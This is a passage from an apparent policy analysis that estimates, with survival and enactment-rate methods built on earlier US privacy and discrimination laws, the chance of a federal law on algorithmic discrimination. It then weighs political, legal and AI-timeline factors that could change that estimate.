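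The date of the first state's law reveals little about how long the others took, because the first state is by definition the fastest. McCammon (1998), in *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research*, followed a different group of laws state by state: those that limited women's working hours, set their minimum wages or banned them from night work. Massachusetts passed the first in 1874. By McCammon's yearly counts, it took until the end of 1911, 37 years later, for more than half the states to have one, and eight states never passed any.

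### From first bill to national law

This class matters most for a forecast because a national law protects people wherever they live. It contains seven proposals in Congress about how companies judge people or handle the data they use to judge them. The four on credit reporting, equal credit, lie detectors and genetic discrimination became law. The three on data brokers, face recognition and algorithmic accountability were still not law in December 2026. The class excludes the broad civil rights acts of the 1960s, which Congress wrote for a much larger purpose.

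Where the month of a first bill is unknown, the count starts in the middle of that year. The four laws took 1.8, 2.3, 12.4 and 17.0 years, with a median of 7.4. But the data broker proposal has already gone 21.8 years without becoming law, longer than any of the four, and the other two proposals have gone nearly eight. Using 7.4 years as the typical wait would ignore these three cases, which have all exceeded it.

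The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 and which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains it with ten invented hospital patients, some of whom leave the study before their outcome is known. Those patients count until they leave. A pending proposal likewise counts as "still waiting" up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

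The method moves along the time scale and stops at each enactment. There it divides the number of proposals that remain without a law by the number that were waiting just before. Multiplying these fractions gives the share of proposals still without a law at time *t*:

S(*t*) = product of (*n* − *d*) / *n* over every enactment up to *t*

Here *n* is the number still waiting just before an enactment and *d* is the number enacted at that point.

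| Years since first bill | Event | Waiting just before | Fraction left | Share still without a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Credit reporting enacted | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 2.3 | Equal credit enacted | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 7.7 | Algorithmic accountability, still pending | 5 | No change | 71% |
| 7.8 | Face recognition, still pending | 4 | No change | 71% |
| 12.4 | Genetic discrimination enacted | 3 | 2/3 | 48% |
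| 17.0 | Lie detectors enacted | 2 | 1/2 | 24% |
| 21.8 | Data brokers, still pending | 1 | No change | 24% |

The third enactment, the genetics law, came after 12.4 years. Only three proposals, including that one, had a history that long, so its passage cut the share still without a law by a third, to below half. The median wait is therefore 12.4 years, five years longer than when the pending cases are left out.

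Seven cases are too few to estimate that number precisely. The usual margin-of-error formula, which D'Arrigo and colleagues also give, puts the share still waiting at 12.4 years between 3 and 92 percent. One more proposal that had waited thirteen years without success would raise the median to 17 years.

The method also depends on three assumptions, listed by D'Arrigo and colleagues: cases that drop out have the same prospects as those that stay, early and late cases have the same chances, and the dates are exact. The three pending proposals drop out only because the count ends in December 2026, so they don't violate the first assumption. Most of the dates are accurate to within a few months. The assumption about early and late cases is doubtful, since both of the quick laws date from the 1970s.

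### An enactment rate

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a law within five years with a simpler calculation. The seven waits add up to 70.8 bill-years, where one bill-year is one proposal waiting one year. Congress passed four laws in that time, so the enactment rate *r* is 4 divided by 70.8, or about 5.6 percent a year. McCammon calculates the same kind of rate for each year separately, dividing the laws passed that year by the number of states that did not yet have one.

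If the rate stays constant, the chance that a pending proposal becomes law within *n* years is:

1 − exp(−*rn*)

The chance is 25 percent for five years, where *rn* is 0.28, and 43 percent for ten years. It reaches 50 percent after a little over twelve years, which would be early 2039 for a bill pending in December 2026.

The rate is uncertain because it rests on only four laws, and chance could easily have produced two or seven. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 14.5 percent a year. If the true rate were 1.5 percent, Congress would pass four or more laws in 70.8 bill-years only one time in forty, and if it were 14.5 percent, Congress would pass four or fewer equally rarely. The chance of a law within five years could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 52 percent.

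These figures include the 7.7 years that algorithmic accountability has already gone without a law, because that delay is some evidence about how much longer a law will take. Excluding those years, to forecast only from other technologies, raises the chance of a law within five years to 27 percent. Also excluding face recognition, since it relies on AI too, raises it to 30 percent.

If the rate were constant, a proposal's age would not affect its chance of becoming law. The seven cases don't fit that pattern closely. Congress passed two laws within two and a half years of the first bill, then none until the thirteenth year. Only the proposals on genetics, lie detectors and data brokers have waited much longer than the 7.7 years that algorithmic accountability has waited so far. Of those three, one became law within five years after the 7.7-year mark and another within ten. Those proportions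 would give an AI law a 33 percent chance of passing within five years and a 67 percent chance within ten, but three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Larger samples suggest the opposite. González-Aller (2018), in *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, studied bills in the House of Representatives from 1979 to 2015 and found that reintroduced bills were less likely to succeed. This may be partly because the easier bills pass early and leave the harder ones behind. Suppose 50 proposals have a 50 percent chance of passing each year and another 50 have a 2 percent chance. The average chance is 26 percent in the first year. After five years, nearly all the easy ones have passed and the average among those left is below 4 percent, although no single proposal has become harder to pass. The sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act have introduced new versions three times, so assuming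 a constant rate may overstate its chance of passing.

Rates can also jump. In McCammon's data, no state passed a law protecting women workers between 1875 and 1884, but six of the twenty states still without one passed one in 1913. A rate averaged over many decades would have been too high for the earlier period and much too low for 1913.

### How much the choices matter

Each row of the next table changes one decision and recalculates the chance of a national law.

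| Version | Laws | Bill-years | Rate per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven proposals | 4 | 70.8 | 5.6% | 25% | 43% |
| Without algorithmic accountability | 4 | 63.1 | 6.3% | 27% | 47% |
| Without it or face recognition | 4 | 55.3 | 7.2% | 30% | 51% |
| Only the years since 1980 | 2 | 58.2 | 3.4% | 16% | 29% |
| Later first bills for genetics and data brokers | 4 | 58.3 | 6.9% | 29% | 50% |
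| Counting the 2024 law on foreign data sales | 5 | 68.1 | 7.3% | 31% | 52% |
| Without equal credit | 3 | 68.5 | 4.4% | 20% | 35% |
| With the failed 1979 bill on credit scoring | 4 | 118.2 | 3.4% | 16% | 29% |

The era makes one of the largest differences. Before 1980, Congress passed two laws in 12.6 bill-years, or 16 percent a year. Since then the rate has been about a fifth of that. The drop fits Marchant's claim that legislatures have slowed down, but chance could also explain it. Even if the rate had never changed, at least two of the four laws would have passed before 1980 about 15 percent of the time. Choosing 1980 as the dividing line after seeing the dates weakens the evidence further.

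The estimate depends less on which bill is counted as the first. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (Burstein, Froese and Bauldry, 2005) defines a proposal as a set of identical or nearly identical bills introduced in one or more congresses. That is stricter than the rule used here, which treats every federal bill on data brokers since 2005 as one continuing effort. If the data broker count starts instead with the Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014, and the genetics count starts in 1999, when the bill first covered jobs, the five-year chance rises from 25 to 29 percent.

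The selection of cases is the more serious problem. Burstein and colleagues complain that research on Congress concentrates on bills that passed and on issues that were important or controversial. In their random sample of 60 proposals from the 1989–1990 Congress, most stayed on the agenda only briefly. The seven proposals here all attracted enough attention to enter the historical record, so the class probably misses proposals that failed and were forgotten.

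How a single failed bill is counted can change the estimate considerably. Treating Senator Carl Levin's 1979 bill on credit scoring as still pending adds 47 bill-years and cuts the five-year chance to 16 percent. Counting it only until the end of that Congress fits the definition of a pending bill better, and adds just a year and a half, which changes almost nothing. But if every abandoned proposal drops out as soon as its sponsor gives up, the calculation leaves out what giving up indicates about the chance of success, which violates the first assumption that D'Arrigo and colleagues list.

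Equal credit arguably does not belong in the class, because the 1974 act was not mainly a response to scoring. Without it, the chance is 20 percent. On the other hand, Congress did legislate on data brokers in 2024, when it banned certain sales to foreign adversaries. Counting that law raises the chance to 31 percent, though it does not cover domestic sales.

Any case belongs to many classes, and each can give a different probability, which philosophers of statistics call the reference class problem. Algorithmic accountability is an antidiscrimination proposal, like the equal credit and genetics proposals. Congress passed two of those three in 22.4 bill-years, which implies a 36 percent chance of passage within five years. Algorithmic accountability is also one of three proposals about data and software introduced since 2000, and Congress has passed none of those in 37.3 bill-years.

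A class without any laws has no median lag, and dividing zero laws by 37.3 bill-years would imply that Congress will never act. Engineers face the same problem when they test a part that never fails. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a guide for reliability software, describes the usual solution, which is to find the highest failure rate at which a run without failures would still be reasonably likely. At a rate of 8 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no law in 37.3 bill-years, so higher rates are hard to believe. That puts the upper limit on the chance of a law within five years at about 33 percent. For a single best guess, engineers often use the rate that gives a run without failures a 50 percent chance. Here that rate is 1.9 percent a year, or 9 percent in five years, although PTC warns that this kind of estimate needs careful interpretation.

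AI's own record is too short to use alone. Based on the 7.7 years since the first algorithmic accountability bill, the same cap on the five-year chance is 86 percent, which rules out very little.

The five-year chance stays between 16 and 31 percent under every alternative in the table. Random variation alone gives a wider interval, 7 to 52 percent, so adding cases would improve the forecast more than arguing further over these seven.

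### From enactment to effect

The four older federal laws took effect quickly after they were passed. The delay was six months for credit reporting and for lie detectors, a year for equal credit, and eighteen months for the employment rules on genetics. The median was nine months.

Laws on AI have taken longer. Illinois's law on video interviews applied after five months and the state's ban on discriminatory effects after seventeen, while New York City began enforcing its audit law after twenty. The median of those three lags is seventeen months. Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it applied, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI will apply at least forty months after the AI Act entered into force. Including those two laws raises the median to twenty months.

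A forecast therefore needs a further stage for laws that legislators delay, narrow or repeal. All four of the older federal laws took effect. So did three of the four American AI laws whose outcome is known, or 75 percent, with Colorado's 2024 act the exception. Across both groups, seven of eight laws took effect, or 88 percent. Both percentages are generous, because they count a law as a success even if it requires very little.

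Laws can still be repealed after they take effect. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* tracks landmark federal laws passed between 1951 and 2006 and finds that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls. It counts a law as repealed if Congress removes even one provision, so large laws are especially likely to count. For the health care law of 2010, which had an estimated 1,300 provisions, it put the chance of Congress repealing at least one provision, though not necessarily the whole law, within a single two-year term at 52 to 69 percent, depending on who won the coming elections.

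An analysis of repeals from 1877 to 2012, published by LSE (2015), found that they cluster when an ideologically united party takes control of Congress after a long time in the minority. An AI law passed on a party-line vote would be most at risk of repeal after such a change.

Laws that pass tend to last. *How long do policy changes matter* compares state policies that narrowly won a referendum with policies that narrowly lost, using more than 800 cases since 1900. Winning made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in place 20, 40 or even 100 years later. If a narrow defeat only postponed a policy by a few years, the gap between winners and losers would soon close, so many of the policies that lost must have gone unadopted for decades. This is another reason to keep unsuccessful bills in the count.

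Combining the stages gives an estimate for AI. Suppose a federal law on algorithmic discrimination would apply a year after Congress passes it. To protect anyone by December 2031, it must pass by December 2030, which has a 20 percent chance at the rate for all seven proposals. Because only 88 percent of laws took effect after passing, the chance of protection by December 2031 is 18 percent. The same calculation gives 35 percent for December 2036. Using only the record of AI laws for the last stage lowers these chances to 15 and 30 percent.

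Because the enactment rate is uncertain, the estimate for 2031 ranges from 5 to 38 percent and the estimate for 2036 from 11 to 64 percent. These ranges do not account for how AI differs from credit files, polygraphs and genes.

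## Whether the past record applies to AI

Judging by earlier proposals, there is about an 18 percent chance that a federal law on algorithmic discrimination will protect anyone by December 2031. That estimate treats AI as one more technology like the polygraph or the genetic test. Some people expect Congress to move faster on AI than it did on those technologies, and others expect it to move more slowly. Some legal scholars think asking how far the law lags is the wrong question.

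### Models to copy

Legislators who want a law on AI can now copy existing ones, such as the EU's AI Act or the Illinois ban on hiring software with discriminatory effects. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, quotes the lawyer Omer Tene, who expects Congress to draw on the laws of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. Manny Rutinel, one of the main drafters of Colorado's 2024 act, won a U.S. House seat in November 2026.

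Earlier Congresses also had state laws to copy. Massachusetts banned employers from requiring lie detector tests 29 years before Congress did, and Wisconsin passed its genetics law 17 years before GINA. Sponsors have had a bill on algorithmic accountability ready since 2019, but they lack the votes to pass it, and having a state law to copy does not change that. Copying can also spread a weak law. A state that copied Colorado's law today would require notices and human review, but it would not require anyone to look for discrimination.

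Europe provides better evidence that AI regulation is moving quickly. In *Accountability in AI*, Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) judged that AI was going from general principles to EU regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted its directive 15 years later. For AI, the OECD published principles in 2019 and the European Commission proposed a law in 2021. Their estimate compared a finished law with a proposal, but later dates now allow a fairer comparison.

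| | Data Protection Directive | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | 1980 | Not applicable | 2019 |
| Commission's proposal | 1990 | January 2012 | April 2021 |
| Adopted | 1995 | 2016 | 2024 |
| Main duties apply | 1998 | May 2018 | December 2027 (high-risk systems) |

Data protection took 18 years to get from OECD principles to legal duties, and AI should take eight, so the 2021 judgement has held up. But Percy and colleagues acknowledge that the OECD may have been late on data protection and early on AI. Counting from the Commission's proposal avoids that problem, and shows that the AI Act's high-risk duties will take six years and seven months, slightly longer than the GDPR took. AI regulation reached the proposal stage quickly but has moved at an ordinary pace since.

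### State laws and sudden shocks

American states copy one another's policies. The political scientist Jack Walker showed this in 1969 by tracing 88 programmes from state to state, and he found that large, wealthy states usually adopted them first. Biometric law spread in a similar way, from Illinois to Texas within a year and to Washington within nine years.

More states may now act on AI. Democrats gained governorships and several state legislative chambers in November 2026, and one lawyer told Bracy that stalled bills could be reconsidered. Several Republican-controlled states have also passed AI laws, though less far-reaching ones. The same lawyer noted that the Trump administration had helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida.

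State laws do not reliably lead to a federal one. Congress regulated credit reports and banned sex discrimination in credit when only a few states had acted. It did not act on lie detectors until about twenty states had restricted them, or on genetic discrimination at work until 34 states had laws on it. Opponents of GINA, the federal genetic discrimination law, cited the state laws as a reason not to pass it.

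In a 2006 study of American smoking bans, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found that city bans made a statewide ban more likely where the state had a professional legislature and strong health groups. Elsewhere, city bans could make a statewide ban less likely because they relieved the pressure on the state to act.

Sudden events might speed up lawmaking. Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters affect policy, used the term "focusing events" for rare events that do obvious harm and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), Samuel Hammond predicted that AI would produce such an event. His precedent was COVID-19. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

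These cases suggest that Congress responds to shocks more readily by introducing bills than by passing them. The ChoicePoint breach led to bills within weeks, but 21 years later Congress still has not passed a general law on data brokers. Democrats proposed a moratorium on face recognition in June 2020, the month newspapers reported Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, and it has not passed either. States and agencies have responded more readily. Illinois had its biometric law in force seven months after Pay By Touch closed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acted five weeks after the flash crash.

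None of the four federal laws used to calculate the estimate followed a single shock. They better fit John Kingdon's argument in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and that this "window" soon closes. For years, the problem GINA addressed was known and the bill was finished, but Congress passed it only after the 2006 election changed which party controlled the House.

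Congress has already passed one law quickly in response to AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, and the president signed it in May 2025. The victims usually know what happened to them, and few people would defend the practice. But a biased hiring program rejects people one at a time, and they don't know why, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of public event that pushes lawmakers to act.

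A shock involving AI is more likely to be a cyberattack or an accident than a case of discrimination, and the law that follows will probably address that type of shock. Congress took only seven weeks to ban data brokers from selling Americans' data to certain foreign countries, but the ban did not cover sales to American landlords.

### A divided government

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. President Trump will therefore face an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term. Congress passed all four of the earlier laws under a Republican president and Democratic majorities in both chambers, so divided government does not necessarily mean delay.

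The next table divides the same seven proposals and 70.8 bill-years by who was in power.

| Congress and president | Bill-years | Laws | Laws per bill-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Congress, Republican president | 14.5 | 4 | 28% |
| Democratic Congress, Democratic president | 12.0 | 0 | 0% |
| All other combinations | 44.3 | 0 | 0% |

Using the 28 percent figure would be unwise, because nothing suggests that these bills needed a Republican president, and the pattern appeared only after sorting a handful of laws whose dates were already known. But Democratic control of Congress might matter, because most of these proposals had Democratic sponsors and the majority party decides which bills get a vote. Combining the first two rows gives four laws in 26.5 bill-years, or 15 percent a year. If that rate applies until January 2029 and the average rate applies after that, the chance of Congress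 passing a law on algorithmic discrimination within five years rises from 25 to about 38 percent.

The president is the main reason to doubt this. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto any federal legislation. President Bush had supported a ban on genetic discrimination since 2001, but Trump has told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and has attacked Colorado's 2024 act by name in an order.

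Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. If no such law can pass until Trump leaves office, and the average rate applies afterwards, the five-year chance falls to 15 percent.

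The federal retreat from disparate impact could also provoke a response. After the Supreme Court weakened disparate impact in 1989, Congress passed a bill to restore it. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill in 1990, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, but he signed a revised version in 1991. This took two years, but Congress was restoring a protection that workers had relied on since 1971. A law covering every important use of AI would be new, and companies would have more reason to fight it.

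Companies fought the polygraph ban and GINA too. Both laws passed with exemptions that answered some of the objections, so industry opposition affected what the laws covered as well as how long they took. The AI industry may have less influence after the midterms. Hashim reports that an industry political group, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered. But Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's warning that many people expected Congress to regulate social media after 2016, but it never meaningfully did and left the task mainly to judges and juries.

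*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the election upset Republican plans to override state AI laws, which should help the states. But Democrats could still trade an override for a federal law that companies would accept, since many companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty. Such a bargain could bring a federal law sooner but remove protection that job applicants in Illinois already have.

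### Dickinson's case for general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) argues against trying to close the lag. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then legislate, as they did with the printing press. Dickinson thinks they should usually leave new technologies to general law, particularly the common law that judges have built up case by case.

Defamation is one of his examples. If a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court can decide whether the developer is liable without a new statute. Liability depends on whether the developer was at fault and published the claim, not on whether a human composed it. Courts have handled similar mistakes before, including a libel claim against a telephone company whose directory changed a garage's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear".

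Dickinson argues that special laws do harm because legislators cannot know enough about a changing technology, and because large companies have the most influence over rules for their own industry. Specific rules also become outdated and are difficult to repeal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which ended the long lag on computer hacking, became outdated in this way. The act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer. Once computers were common at work, prosecutors could argue that breaking an employer's computer policy was a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

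Several cases involving predictive technology support him. The compulsory sickle-cell screening laws of 1970 to 1972 were passed quickly and made matters worse. The polygraph ban left employers free to switch to written honesty tests. Existing general laws were also applied to Facebook's housing advertisements, Rite Aid's face recognition and SafeRent's tenant scores.

But Dickinson's main examples are defamation, accidents and consumer fraud, which judges had dealt with for generations. The common law never developed similar rules against discrimination, and it generally let a private employer reject an applicant for any reason, including race. General discrimination law therefore consists mostly of statutes such as Title VII, which legislators took a long time to pass.

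Dickinson also wants innovation to proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. That works if people know when they have been harmed. A car crash victim knows, but an applicant whom a program ranked 400th usually does not.

Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, published in 2024, finds the existing general law too weak. It makes three complaints:

- Courts have narrowed disparate impact and may narrow it further. The Supreme Court upheld it in housing by only five votes to four, and one of the five has since retired.
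- Enforcement rises and falls with the party of the president.
- Much of the economy has no such law. No general federal ban on disparate impact covers health care or the sale of goods and services, for instance, unless the organisation receives federal money.

The first two complaints look stronger now than in 2024. Since then, the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its credit rules and the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate impact cases. As a remedy, Brookings proposes a federal ban on disparate impact wherever AI affects people's rights and opportunities, and would let individuals enforce the ban in court. It asked Congress to make this a priority in early 2025, but Congress did not.

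The two positions are closer than they seem, because Dickinson objects most to detailed rules and prefers broad standards that courts can apply to new facts. Disparate impact is such a standard. It applied to a written test at a power station in 1971, and it now applies to hiring software, without anyone having to rewrite it. His argument is much stronger against a statute that prescribes a particular bias audit for a particular kind of model than against extending disparate impact to tutoring prices or hospital software. It arguably favours that extension, for human decisions as well as automated ones.

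### Jasanoff and the idea of a lag

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, rejects the idea that law lags behind technology. It is a serious misrepresentation, according to the University of Oxford's description of her 2025–26 Clarendon lectures. She holds that law and technology shape each other, a process she calls co-production.

In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) traces the idea of "law lag" to William Ogburn. She thinks it persists partly because judges, who would look illegitimate if they openly made law, present new ideas as old ones, while scientists win prizes for novelty. Her example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 decision that allowed a patent on a living organism. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no court could stop scientific inquiry any more than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the decision effectively created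 a new kind of property, and investment in biotechnology followed.

Comparing only the dates of a technology and the statute that followed it misses how laws have influenced the use of predictive technology. Federal credit rules let lenders consider age only in a statistically sound scoring system, which gave them a reason to adopt scoring. The 1964 Civil Rights Act expressly allowed professionally developed job tests, and testing increased. When the credit reporting law restricted the use of individual scores in marketing, credit bureaus sold neighbourhood averages instead.

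Jasanoff's argument makes it less certain when a lag began, because earlier law helped create some of the practices that later laws addressed. It also suggests that companies will design the hiring software of 2035 around the laws of 2026. If those laws cover only fully automated decisions, many employers will avoid them by having a person click "approve" on the software's decisions.

The dates of the laws still mattered to the people affected, however law and technology had shaped each other. A woman whom a store refused credit in 1973 because she was married had no federal remedy, but by 1976 she would have had one.

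### The value of waiting

There is also an economic case for delay. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) compares regulation to a real option in finance, which is the right, but not the duty, to make an investment. A company unsure whether a factory will be profitable may do better to wait for more information than to build now. Rinehart argues that regulators should likewise value the ability to act later, which they partly give up by acting today.

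Suppose a law requiring bias audits would do $10 million of good a year if audits work and waste $6 million a year if they do not. Both outcomes are equally likely, and only the next ten years matter. Passing the law now is worth $20 million on average, which is half of $100 million minus half of $60 million. If two years of study would settle whether audits work, waiting is worth $40 million on average, because the legislature would pass the law only if audits work, and the remaining eight years would then bring $80 million of good.

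This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the legislature cannot undo a mistake. If it could repeal a failed law after two years, the loss in the bad case would be only $12 million, and passing the law now would be worth $44 million. An expiry date in the statute would have the same effect. Without one, a bad law may last, since state policies that narrowly win a referendum tend to survive for decades.

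The second assumption is that the legislature can act as soon as the study is finished. If Congress needed another five years after the study, only three of the ten years would be left. Waiting would be worth $15 million, less than acting immediately. Rinehart's argument is therefore much stronger for an agency that already has the power to act than for Congress, where the median wait from first bill to law was over twelve years.

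Lawmakers also need to learn something while they wait. Rinehart notes that existing law lets regulators and courts deal with many problems in the meantime, and what they find can guide a later statute. But French lenders that could not record their customers' race could have waited forty years without learning whether their scores discriminated. California requires employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years. Rules like this cost little and make waiting worthwhile because somebody can later check what happened.

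### How forecasters have done

Hammond bet on the 2023 prediction. He would win $400 if Congress passed "major AI regulation" and the president signed it by January 10, 2025, and lose $800 otherwise. At those stakes, a bettor breaks even if the chance of winning is 67 percent, although Hammond also wrote that the chance might not be high in absolute terms.

Congress passed no broad AI law by the deadline. But the bet required only a law in one of several areas, including "Privacy and Data Rights", so someone could have argued that the 2024 ban on selling data to foreign adversaries qualified. Hammond was wrong to expect a sudden change so soon, but his general point, that average rates miss such changes, may still be right.

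The Foundation for American Innovation also cites a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In August 2023, the forecast gave a 75 percent chance that laws requiring AI systems that imitate humans to identify themselves would be "in place" before 2025. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains such a rule, but the rule was not due to apply until August 2026, so whether this happened before 2025 depends on what "in place" means.

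The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* sets the clearest terms for what counts as regulating AI systems and their development. A bill had to become law before January 1, 2026, mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology regulation. Executive orders, general privacy laws and research funding did not count. The question's introduction excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act because that act regulates published content rather than AI systems.

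The final forecast from RAND's group was 1 percent, and no such law passed. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so zero is a perfect score. RAND's forecasters scored 0.0001, while Hammond's break-even odds would score 0.44 if he lost. This comparison favors RAND's group because its final forecast came just before the deadline, when a bill had almost no time left to pass. A fairer test would use forecasts made a year or more ahead.

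Hashim's forecast after the midterms is harder to score because he gives no probability or exact deadline. He suspects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The bill he describes is about dangerous models, so it could pass without helping anyone rejected by a hiring program.

RAND's question would not settle that either, because any binding rule on AI systems would count. A useful question about discrimination would be narrower. It could be whether, by December 31, 2031, private companies will be subject to a federal statute that names AI or automated decisions and forbids discriminatory effects in hiring, credit, insurance or housing. A law that only required notices would not count, nor would one that had passed but not taken effect.

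### If AI advances much faster than the law

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. All the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

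The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. His median date for full automation was 2040, but he still saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

On the faster forecast, a new federal law on algorithmic discrimination will almost certainly come too late to affect the transition. Colorado's notice and review law will apply from January 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties from December 2027 unless legislators postpone them again. Americans outside Colorado will mostly have the general laws they have now. Erdil's median date leaves more time. If Congress keeps to its average rate, the chance that it will pass a federal law by the end of 2039 is about 52 percent. Allowing a year for the law to take effect, and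 a one-in-eight risk that it never does, the chance that it will be in effect by the end of 2040 is about 46 percent.

A legal delay of the same length can also do more harm when use of a technology is growing quickly. Suppose software makes one million hiring decisions this year and the number doubles each year. It would make 31 million decisions over five years, 24 million of them in the last two. A sixth year without a law would add another 32 million, more than the first five years combined. A delay that did limited harm with polygraphs, which employers used about two million times a year at their peak, could do far more with software that screens applicants for thousands of employers.

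Fast progress would also make a detailed statute outdated sooner. Illinois wrote its 2019 law for software that analyses video interviews, and within a few years employers could use a general-purpose language model to read the whole application. A broad ban on discriminatory effects would cover both tools. Dickinson's preference for general standards is most persuasive here, provided that the standard is in force and rejected applicants can get the evidence to use it.

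AI might help legislators draft bills and regulators test software, but it would not necessarily shorten the lag. Proposals on genetics and data brokers waited for years because committee chairs would not schedule votes or because the parties could not agree on whether to override state law, not because nobody could write the text.
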